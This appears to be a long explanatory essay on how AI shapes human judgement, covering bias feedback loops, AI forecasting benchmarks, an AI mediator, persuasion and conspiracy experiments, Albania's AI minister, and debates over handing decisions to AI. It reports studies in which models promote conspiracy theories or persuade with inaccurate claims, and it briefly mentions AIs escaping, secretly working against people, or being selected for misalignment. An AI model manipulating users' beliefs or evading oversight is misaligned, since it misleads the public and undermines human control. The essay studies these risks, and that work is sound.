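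People follow moral advice from chatbots, sometimes without realising it. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers both for and against. They showed one answer to each of 767 Americans, who then judged a similar dilemma. Participants' judgements moved towards the answer they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have judged the same way without it. Good presentation may add to the effect. Dolan mentions another study in which people rated a model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than an expert ethicist's.

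### When everyone asks the same model

People can also pick up a model's biases by repeatedly seeing its answers. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers labelled 65% of the sets sad. A new group of 50 then gave their own answers and saw the program's after each one. They answered "sad" half the time at first and 61% of the time by the last round. People who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased.

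The program exaggerated the bias because its training answers were noisy. Suppose the answers are random except that 53% of them are "sad". The faces don't help predict the answers, so a program is right most often if it always says "sad". When the researchers trained the program on such answers, it did this. When they trained it on accurate answers with the same small bias, the bias did not grow. Institutions that train programs on inconsistent human decisions, as Amsterdam did, should therefore expect small prejudices to grow.

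Accurate programs had the opposite effect. In a second task, participants estimated the percentage of dots on a screen that were moving right. Working with an accurate program cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, while a biased one made their estimates more biased. They noticed the accurate program's influence more than the biased one's, although both influences were equally strong. These were split-second judgements with no moral content, but a third experiment was closer to ordinary life. After people saw AI-generated pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men, they were more likely to pick a white man from a set of photographs as the probable manager.

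A shared adviser can make a group less accurate even while making its individual members more accurate. For example, 101 people might vote on a yes-or-no question, each with an independent 60% chance of being right, and some of them might then copy a model that is right 80% of the time.

| People who copy the model | Average person is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 98% |
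| 20 | 64% | 87% |
| 50 | 70% | 80% |
| All 101 | 80% | 80% |

Each person who copies the model raises the group's average accuracy but makes the majority less likely to be right, because the copiers' errors no longer cancel out. When 50 people copy a model that is wrong, the other 51 would all have to be right to outvote them. Real voters read the same news and make some of the same mistakes, so their majority would be right less than 98% of the time. If most people share an error that the model avoids, such as neglecting base rates, relying on the same model would improve the group's decisions too. The danger is greatest on questions where people disagree for many different reasons and the model has a consistent slant.

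Consulting models from several companies helps less than it might seem. Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and the more accurate models had especially similar errors. In Kraishan's study, all seven models, from four developers, leaned the same way on five of the six biases.

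Forming an opinion before asking the model is sensible, but may not be enough to prevent bias. Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered before seeing the program's answer, and still became more biased over time.

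## AI forecasters and AI mediators

If everyone consults the same chatbot, their errors become more alike, but developers are also building AI tools to help groups decide better. An AI forecaster estimates how likely an event is, so that officials can prepare for it. An AI mediator drafts a statement that people who disagree might all accept. People still make the final decision, so these tools are easier to defend than handing the decision to AI. But an AI that can write statements a group will accept may also be good at misleading the group.

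### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that guides its research. Suppose a minister wants to know how likely a port strike is before March. A typical system works in five steps:

1. It splits the question into smaller ones, such as when the dockworkers' contract expires and how often their union's threats have ended in strikes.
2. It searches for documents and discards any that are irrelevant or out of date.
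3. Several models, or several runs of one model, each estimate a probability.
4. The program averages these estimates, or another model compares the reasoning behind them and settles on one figure.
5. The program may then calibrate the result, which means adjusting it to match the system's record. If events it rated at 90% have happened only 80% of the time, it lowers the next 90% to 80%.

Cassi AI's system, one of the most accurate, broadly follows the first four steps, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of a similar system from the start-up FutureSearch, which was asked whether the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system read 16 websites within two minutes and gave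 a probability of 7% after five minutes. Its stated reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that few people would use a nasal spray every day to prevent a mild illness.

The main advantage of AI forecasters is speed. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopia's election board. But the system also has human faults, such as overconfidence and mishandling probabilities.

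### How to score a forecast

Forecasters are usually compared by their Brier scores, where lower is better. The score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event happens, a forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and a forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If it doesn't happen, the same forecasts score 0.64 and 0.36, so the bolder forecast does worse. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

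This scoring rule rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if she says so. If she says 100% instead, she can expect a worse score of 0.30.

Combining estimates also improves the score under this rule. Forecasts of 80% and 60% average to 70%, which scores 0.09 if the event happens, while the two separate forecasts score 0.10 on average. The average of different forecasts always scores better than the forecasts do on average, though the gain is small when the models make the same mistakes.

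### Comparisons with superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the main test comparing AI systems with superforecasters. Epoch AI explains that the test has two kinds of question. Market questions come mostly from prediction markets, where people bet on events. A program generates dataset questions, such as whether a share price will rise, from databases.

AI has quickly caught up with superforecasters. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, projected that AI would match them in November 2026. By July the institute reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first AI to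 rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the remaining gap could be due to chance, which is a weaker claim than "equally good". For Google DeepMind's system, a gap that large would appear about 14% of the time even if the system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, and the newest systems answered different questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty but says the comparison becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

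In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had challenged earlier claims that AI matched superforecasters. In April it put the best AI's score on market questions at 0.059 and the superforecasters' at 0.039. It also noted that four Google DeepMind models had ranked above the superforecasters in March, on a preliminary leaderboard of dataset questions, and only one still did a month later. The company has an obvious commercial interest in the comparison, and July's results have made its figures out of date, but its warning about early rankings is still reasonable.

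A more serious objection, from Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026), is that forecasters on ForecastBench can do well on market questions by copying the market's current price, which they can see and which is already a good estimate. By 11 August, 442 forecasters had scored worse than the price, and none had clearly beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters tested. Market questions therefore partly test whether a forecaster can avoid making a good estimate worse, whereas a minister may need a forecast on a question that has no market price to copy.

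*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters outscored a team of the best bots in all four tournament comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and that their lead was widest in the last. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still rated the professionals ahead and expected AI to pass them in mid-2027. Then on 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

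Telling the Future compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. One season has a limited number of questions, so luck matters, and a program can update every forecast daily while most human entrants have other work. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, but profits are even weaker evidence because people who lose money with an AI forecaster seldom advertise it.

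### Leaked answers and unfamiliar questions

Developers would like to test their systems on past events, because they could then learn from thousands of answers without waiting for new events to unfold. Hindustan Times describes start-ups that give a system only the data available at an earlier date and run the same question repeatedly with different instructions, whereas a person can't forget the outcome and try again.

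Testing a model on past events can leak the answers. The model may have read about the event in training, or someone may have updated an old web page after the event. Even the choice of questions can leak answers. Suppose a developer in 2026 uses only questions whose answers are known, and one of them is whether a certain minister will resign before 2030. The answer must be yes, because nobody could be sure of a no until 2030. ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid these problems by asking about events that have not happened yet.

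Forecasts of unprecedented events are harder to test. A system can count how often union threats led to strikes, but it has no such record for swarms of AI agents taking over much of the internet. Scores would also take a long time to reveal a bad estimate. If the true risk is 1% a year, decades will probably pass without the event. In each of those years, the Brier scores of a forecaster who says 1% and one who says 0.1% will differ by less than 0.0001.

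Officials also need to know what would happen if they adopted a policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but think AI still trails superforecasters on conditional questions.

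Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose troubled and calm years are equally common, and lawmakers are more likely to pass a security rule in troubled years.

| | Troubled year | Calm year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that lawmakers pass the rule | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a serious attack with the rule | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of a serious attack without it | 40% | 10% |

The rule reduces the danger in both kinds of year. But attacks follow 25% of the time when lawmakers pass it and 16% of the time when they don't, because they mostly pass it when trouble is coming. A forecaster who correctly reported these figures could persuade a minister to reject a useful rule. The minister needs a causal forecast, which compares the same year with and without the rule. Causal forecasts are hard to score because only one of the two outcomes happens.

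### From warnings to decisions

People may not act on a warning even when it is accurate. Early-warning systems identified a growing food crisis in Somalia about 11 months before the United Nations declared a famine in July 2011. Researchers later estimated that about 258,000 people died. *Managing Famine Risk* (2013), by Rob Bailey of the think tank Chatham House, describes how donors waited despite the warnings. They feared paying for a disaster that might not come, and American counter-terrorism rules made it legally risky to send aid to areas under the militant group al-Shabaab. More accurate forecasts would have done little about either obstacle.

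Warnings have worked better when officials decided in advance how to respond. Before Bangladesh's 2020 floods, a UN emergency fund agreed which river forecast would release its money. When that forecast came, the fund paid out about $5 million before the water peaked. A government could use AI forecasts in the same way. For example, it could decide that a forecast of a 20% chance of a major AI-enabled cyberattack within six months would trigger extra inspections. Officials would have less opportunity to explain the warning away.

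AI also makes forecasts much cheaper. Astral Codex Ten notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Cheaper forecasts could help a small regulator that cannot afford its own analysts. Hedge funds have been the quickest buyers so far, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, although the start-up Mantic has worked for the British government.

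Institutions that use forecasts will also need to judge them fairly. If a system forecasts an 80% chance of an attack, and ministers act on the warning and prevent it, the system gets a poor score of 0.64. An agency that judged its forecasters only by these scores could punish the most useful ones.

### The Habermas Machine

Better forecasts cannot settle disputes about what people value, but a mediator might. Researchers at Google DeepMind built one called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under fair conditions can reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in Britain. It works as follows:

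1. About five people privately write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many statements that might express the group's shared view.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the statements the group will see.
5. The group ranks these statements, and each person privately criticises the winner.
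6. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements. The group ranks these too, then chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

The Habermas Machine uses full rankings and a voting rule that stops similar drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose three of the five people want a compromise and two want something else. If the model drafts three versions of the compromise and everyone votes only for a favourite, each version might get one vote and the other statement would win with two.

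In one experiment, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the human mediator, with a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. The groups preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. This is a modest advantage over amateurs, and neither side could revise its statement after criticism. A professional mediator who could talk to the group might do better.

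In the main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. Their opinions also converged, with agreement rising by about eight points on average. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise is roughly equivalent to one person switching sides in one of every five groups.

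In another experiment, people read one another's opinions without a mediator and agreement did not change, so mediation did more than expose people to other views. Opinions also converged when the human mediator's statement won, so the process may matter more than whether AI runs it. AI's advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds and could in principle handle much larger groups.

A mediator that seeks approval could side with the majority. The researchers checked this by measuring how closely each statement matched the two sides' opinions. In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Its views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Opinions still shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

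The team also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. After deliberation, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements caused these shifts. But the assembly heard no expert witnesses, and the machine does not check facts, so a group could agree on something false.

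*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments wrote alone and never spoke to one another. They may have accepted a text without learning to trust the people on the other side, which could matter if they later had to carry out a decision together.

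There is little evidence from real decisions so far. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that few researchers have measured whether such tools work. Public bodies have tried simpler ones. In 2024 about 450 people in Taiwan discussed online fraud and manipulated media in small groups with an automated moderator, and the legislature passed a law against online fraud that July. In 2025 nearly 8,000 people in Bowling Green, Kentucky, voted on one another's ideas for the area's future, and Google's AI tools summarised the results. Neither project had a comparison group, so neither can show whether AI improved the decisions.

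### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Other researchers have used AI to correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and their evidence for it, then discussed it with GPT-4 for three rounds. The model responded to that evidence, which a leaflet or television advertisement cannot do. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

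This is some of the best evidence that AI can correct human error, because people had long thought conspiracy beliefs were nearly immune to argument. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the approach to theories about current events, for which reliable evidence may still be scarce.

The same kind of conversation can also spread conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. The table shows how much their belief changed on a scale from 0 to 100.

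| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. When told to promote a theory, however, GPT-5.2 usually argued against it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. True claims were therefore not automatically more persuasive, but a developer could build a model that favoured them.

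In the first experiment, participants rated the model that promoted a theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it. They had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a model that agreed may have pleased them the way sycophancy does.

Two results are more encouraging. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level, although a real manipulator would not arrange a correction minutes later. People were also more careful in public than in private. After conversations against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. Even the most effective promoter raised that share by only about 9 points, and that increase could have been due to chance.

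### AI as a political persuader

Political opinions are also open to this kind of influence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. Telling a model to give facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Using personal information about the user increased the shift in opinion by less than one percentage point.

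The researchers also trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies each time, and the second model picked the one it predicted would change the person's opinion most. The Habermas Machine uses almost the same method but selects for a group's approval. Adding the second model made a small chatbot that anyone can download about as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. Safeguards at a few large companies would not stop people from using such a chatbot.

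Methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to argue by giving information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the most persuasive combination of methods, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. However, telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive. The errors seem to be a side effect of making many claims, so an honest chatbot could be as convincing as a dishonest one.

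*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
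| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still lost to it. When the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as a debater's, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

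AI also influenced how much people donated. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to AI gave 21p more on average and those who talked to canvassers gave 7p more.

Most of these effects faded. AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. Participants were paid to finish conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long. The danger is greater with an assistant that people already talk to every day, because its owner could repeat the message indefinitely.

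### Separating informing from steering

The conspiracy experiments support telling a model to use only accurate claims as a simple safeguard. But GPT-4o could still mislead people under that instruction by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, which a fact-checker who examined each sentence would miss.

Evaluators therefore need to test whole conversations as well as single claims. They could tell a model to argue for some conclusions known to be true and others known to be false, then compare how much people change their minds. A safe public adviser should be much more persuasive when arguing for the true ones. Ordinary GPT-4o failed by this standard, and GPT-5.2 did well. The test does not work for questions of value, such as how many refugees to admit, because evaluators have no correct answer to use.

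For such questions, designers could reward an adviser for improving users' knowledge rather than changing their opinions. After a conversation about refugees, for example, they could test users on facts that are awkward for each side. If users improved only on the facts that favour one policy, the adviser would be steering them. Slower and shorter messages would also give users more time to think of objections, but users would learn less from each conversation.

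People also need to know who gave the model its instructions. Labelling a message only as AI-written does little, because earlier research found that such labels do not make messages less persuasive. A voter would learn more from a notice that a party paid for the chatbot and told it to argue for a tax cut. When AI is used as a mediator, organisers could publish the voting rule and the anonymous opinions so anyone could check whether the final statement reflected them. It also matters that someone independent controls which questions are asked, because a fair process can still serve whoever sets the agenda.

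### The case for building these tools early

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks society should work to get such tools sooner. In its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that AI progress will create both dangers and ways to manage them, so the order in which they arrive matters. They want people to speed up tools for forecasting, judgement and negotiation by preparing data, building the software around the models and helping institutions adopt the tools. Having them even a few months earlier could matter if AI is advancing quickly.

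In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse add that governments cannot leave every hard problem to more capable future AI. Some decisions, such as who may control the most powerful systems, will come before that AI exists and may be difficult to reverse.

One objection is that companies will build these tools anyway. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasters. Spending public money on slightly more accurate forecasts would therefore achieve little. It would do more good to fund things that hedge funds have little reason to buy, such as public tests of causal forecasts, trials of mediators in real councils, and access to these tools for regulators in poor countries.

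Research on these tools can also help manipulators. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the 2026 persuasion experiments, does not let researchers share most of the transcripts, partly because someone could use them to train a more persuasive model. Withholding them makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Forecasting tools carry less of this risk than mediators and debunkers, though a better forecaster could also help an attacker plan.

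Forethought's case also depends on institutions adopting the tools in time, and the pessimists expect institutions to be late. Before the tools are fully reliable, officials can decide which forecasts would trigger action and run AI forecasts alongside their current advice. They would then have a record of which was more accurate before an emergency forced them to choose.

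## Handing decisions over to AI

AI forecasters and mediators leave the final decision to people. Some supporters of corrective AI want to give AI the authority to decide, at least once it decides better than officials do. In September 2025 Albania's government gave an AI system the title of minister. By late 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were publicly arguing about whether any of them wanted to give AI far more authority than that.

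### Albania's AI minister

Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, put an AI system called Diella in charge of public procurement, the contracts through which a government buys goods and construction. Procurement had produced many of the country's corruption scandals, and Albania needs to reduce corruption to join the European Union, which it hopes to do by 2030. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama promised that Diella would award every public tender and make the process entirely free of corruption. The government gave no details of who would supervise Diella or how it would prevent people from manipulating the system.

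Diella had much less legal power than its title suggested. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a person remained answerable for its actions. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* adds that the government did not plan to leave procurement to Diella alone.

The National Agency for Information Society, which runs the government's online services, built Diella with help from Microsoft. Diella began in early 2025 as an assistant that helped people obtain official documents. In December 2025 a court put the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest while prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged tenders. The investigation also covers cooperation with a criminal group, according to a report by the journalists' network OCCRP, relayed by the Albanian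 news site 24 Orë. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the case was still open when Diella completed its first year. The allegations concern the agency's tenders and do not show that anybody tampered with Diella. Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) goes further and calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement.

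Diella seems to have done little procurement so far. MIA's undated announcement, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, reports that the economy minister aimed to bring AI into procurement by autumn of the following year, which means autumn 2026 at the earliest. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that Diella presented a new system of centralised purchasing in a video message in November 2026. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes Rama's prediction that Diella and a second system, Gjoni, will have much greater control over tenders. Diella has no published record of awarding contracts, so nobody can yet say whether it awards them more honestly than officials did.

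An AI with no financial motive can still produce a corrupt result if a corrupt person sets its task. Suppose a program scores two bids to build a road. Firm A bids €8 million and has 5 years' experience, while Firm B bids €10 million and has 20 years' experience. For both price and experience, the better firm gets 100 points and the other gets a proportionate share.

| | Price score | Experience score | Total if price counts for 80% | Total if price counts for 60% |
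|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 100 | 25 | 85 | 70 |
| Firm B | 80 | 100 | 84 | 88 |

An official bribed by Firm B only needs to change the weight given to price before the tender opens. The program then applies the rule without error and costs the public an extra €2 million. Rama now says anyone with doubts will be able to check each tender by hand, which he admits differs from the original plan. These checks may do more against corruption than the AI does, if they also cover who wrote the criteria.

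### The dispute over "handoverism"

*Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over decisions from handing over trust. People hand over decisions when an AI acts without them, or when someone formally approves its choices but in practice accepts whatever it recommends. They hand over trust when an AI could seriously harm them and they rely on it not to. A city that lets a program time its traffic lights hands over many decisions and little trust. A company running a model that only answers questions, but could escape if it tried, hands over few decisions and a lot of trust.

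On 25 November 2026, the news site Axios cited unnamed sources who said it was a common view inside Anthropic that people should give up some decision-making to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, the sources described employees who think humans should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Axios also cited an old company slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box" (Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026)). This reporting suggests that some people at Anthropic have had similar ideas, but it doesn't establish how many do or which decisions they would give up.

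In a post the same day, Dario Amodei called turning governance over to AI a terrible idea and said that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints the post in full. He is more open to letting AI do whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, but he would limit its role in building its own successors and might slow uses that destroy jobs too quickly.

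The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* points out that Amodei did not address two earlier remarks. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be leaders and give orders to people. In February 2026 he said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The first remark was a forecast, so it does not show that he wants this outcome. The second fits his distinction between tasks and government, although he has not said where he draws the line. Zvi Mowshowitz compared the post with Amodei's public record and found them consistent.

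Zvi reports that Jan Leike also rejects handover. Leike works at Anthropic on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. According to Zvi, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wants people to keep control by using trustworthy AI to monitor other AI. Zvi says Barak thinks this would fail on the current path and would need a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak does not know how to set.

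Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, popularised the idea that many in the industry privately expect a handover to AI. He named it in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay based on a lecture he gave at Harvard. The essay is on OpenAI's website but gives only his own views. Ball opposes a handover, and he told Axios that some of the people who expect it also dislike it. His claim is hard to test because he says people usually don't voice the view. Nobody has published a survey of AI company employees on the question, and a critic can always dismiss a denial as an attempt to keep the view quiet.

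Rivals also had commercial reasons to distinguish themselves from Anthropic, which had just listed its shares. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that people should have agency over the future, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, rejected any "handover" of society. OpenAI gave the same reason for the limits it proposed on 30 November. Amodei replied that other companies sell products that automate just as much. Products are a fair test of the slogans because they show what a company is willing to delegate.

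Zvi doubts that the companies have an alternative to handover. Apart from not building superintelligent AI, every other plan he knows of for living with it seems to him unstable or worse. He says the companies' actual plan is to improve today's safety methods a little at a time and hope that wiser AI helps with the rest. If he is right, a company could sincerely reject handover and still end up handing decisions over to AI.

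### The argument for handover

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) is one of the few people who openly argue for handing over power to AI. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* recommends giving most high-stakes decisions to thoroughly tested AIs that reflect on moral questions and change their values as a result. The argument below combines this case with the argument from competition.

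1. People make very costly mistakes about war, disease and dangerous technology.
2. AI may come to make such decisions better, including the moral part of them.
3. When an adviser is better than the person in charge, that person's corrections mostly make things worse.
4. Companies and countries that let AI decide will outcompete those that wait for a person's approval.
5. So people should deliberately give authority to AIs they have chosen with care, before competition gives it to other AIs.

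Evidence supports the third step. In the experiments collected by Vaccaro and colleagues, adding a person to a more accurate AI lowered performance. But those tasks had correct answers, and the question of how much risk one generation may impose on the next has no correct answer that anyone can look up.

Ball explains the fourth step by imagining a company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and allocates capital better than people can. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners will want to remove them. Keeping them also becomes a bigger disadvantage as AI improves. If an AI needs 10 minutes to prepare a contract and a manager needs 50 to review it, a rival that skips the review can work six times as fast. If the AI needs only 5 minutes, the rival can work eleven times as fast.

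However, competition does not select for the wise AI described in the second step. A company under pressure wants a system that wins contracts, and a system that stops to consider whether a contract is fair may lose them. EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability* cites researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that this kind of selection may favour misaligned or uncooperative AI. The fourth step therefore supports rules that bind every competitor at least as strongly as it supports handing decisions over to AI.

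Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* makes a narrower version of the argument, motivated by safety. It holds that people will be unable to control sufficiently capable AIs, so one of the main options is to let AIs do almost all the work of making their successors safe and managing other dangers. For this to go well, the AIs must be good at the job and must not be secretly working against people. Redwood would defer only to AIs slightly above the minimum ability required, presumably because people have a better chance of checking those.

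Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise that people will lose control as AI advances. They expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's work, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea. If they are right, there will be no single moment when people choose whether to hand over control, but people could still delegate too much one job at a time.

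### Coherent extrapolated volition

An AI with authority needs a goal. If its makers write their own values into it, they also write in their mistakes, as the founders of a slave-owning city would have written in their acceptance of slavery. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to avoid this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would work out what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act on the wishes we would then share.

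In "coherent extrapolated volition," "volition" means what a person really wants, which can differ from what she asks for. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and points to box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and respects Fred's volition gives him box B. "Extrapolated" means predicting how a person's wishes would change with better information and more reflection. "Coherent" means acting only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree.

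Suppose 70 of 100 villagers want to ban a vaccine because they wrongly think it causes blindness, and the other 30 object on religious grounds. The 70 would drop their objection if they knew the facts, so the AI would not impose a ban on everyone. It would have no mandate to force the vaccine on the other 30, unless reflection changed their minds too. Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier for people's wishes to block an action than to authorise one, and he wanted to require more agreement for actions that would narrow humanity's future.

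If AI is to correct human bias, somebody must decide what counts as a correction. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the test is people's own standards. A man who thinks cruelty is wrong but ignores it on farms, for example, would be corrected in line with what he would conclude if he applied that principle consistently. The procedure was also meant to select its own replacement, so that the first programmers would not rule forever.

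Nobody knows how to build the AI that Yudkowsky's paper "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" proposes. It would have to predict how billions of people would change after reflection they haven't done, and the result could depend on the order in which it presented facts or arguments. Yudkowsky warned that the paper would go out of date quickly, and he later said that a first advanced AI should attempt something much simpler.

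Consent is another difficulty. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, and the same applies to a hypothetical wish. If a woman votes against a dam and an AI builds it because a wiser version of her would have agreed, the actual woman still has not consented. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* describes a milder process in which AIs show people proposals and revise them in response to what people say, while people improve their views by ordinary means such as reading and conversation. This keeps real people involved, but they will still make mistakes, and an AI that chooses what to show them could steer the result.

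### When values conflict

Extrapolation may also leave people disagreeing. Suppose three equally large groups, all fully informed, rank three uses for a fund.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Medicine | Nature | Poverty relief |
| Group 2 | Nature | Poverty relief | Medicine |
| Group 3 | Poverty relief | Medicine | Nature |

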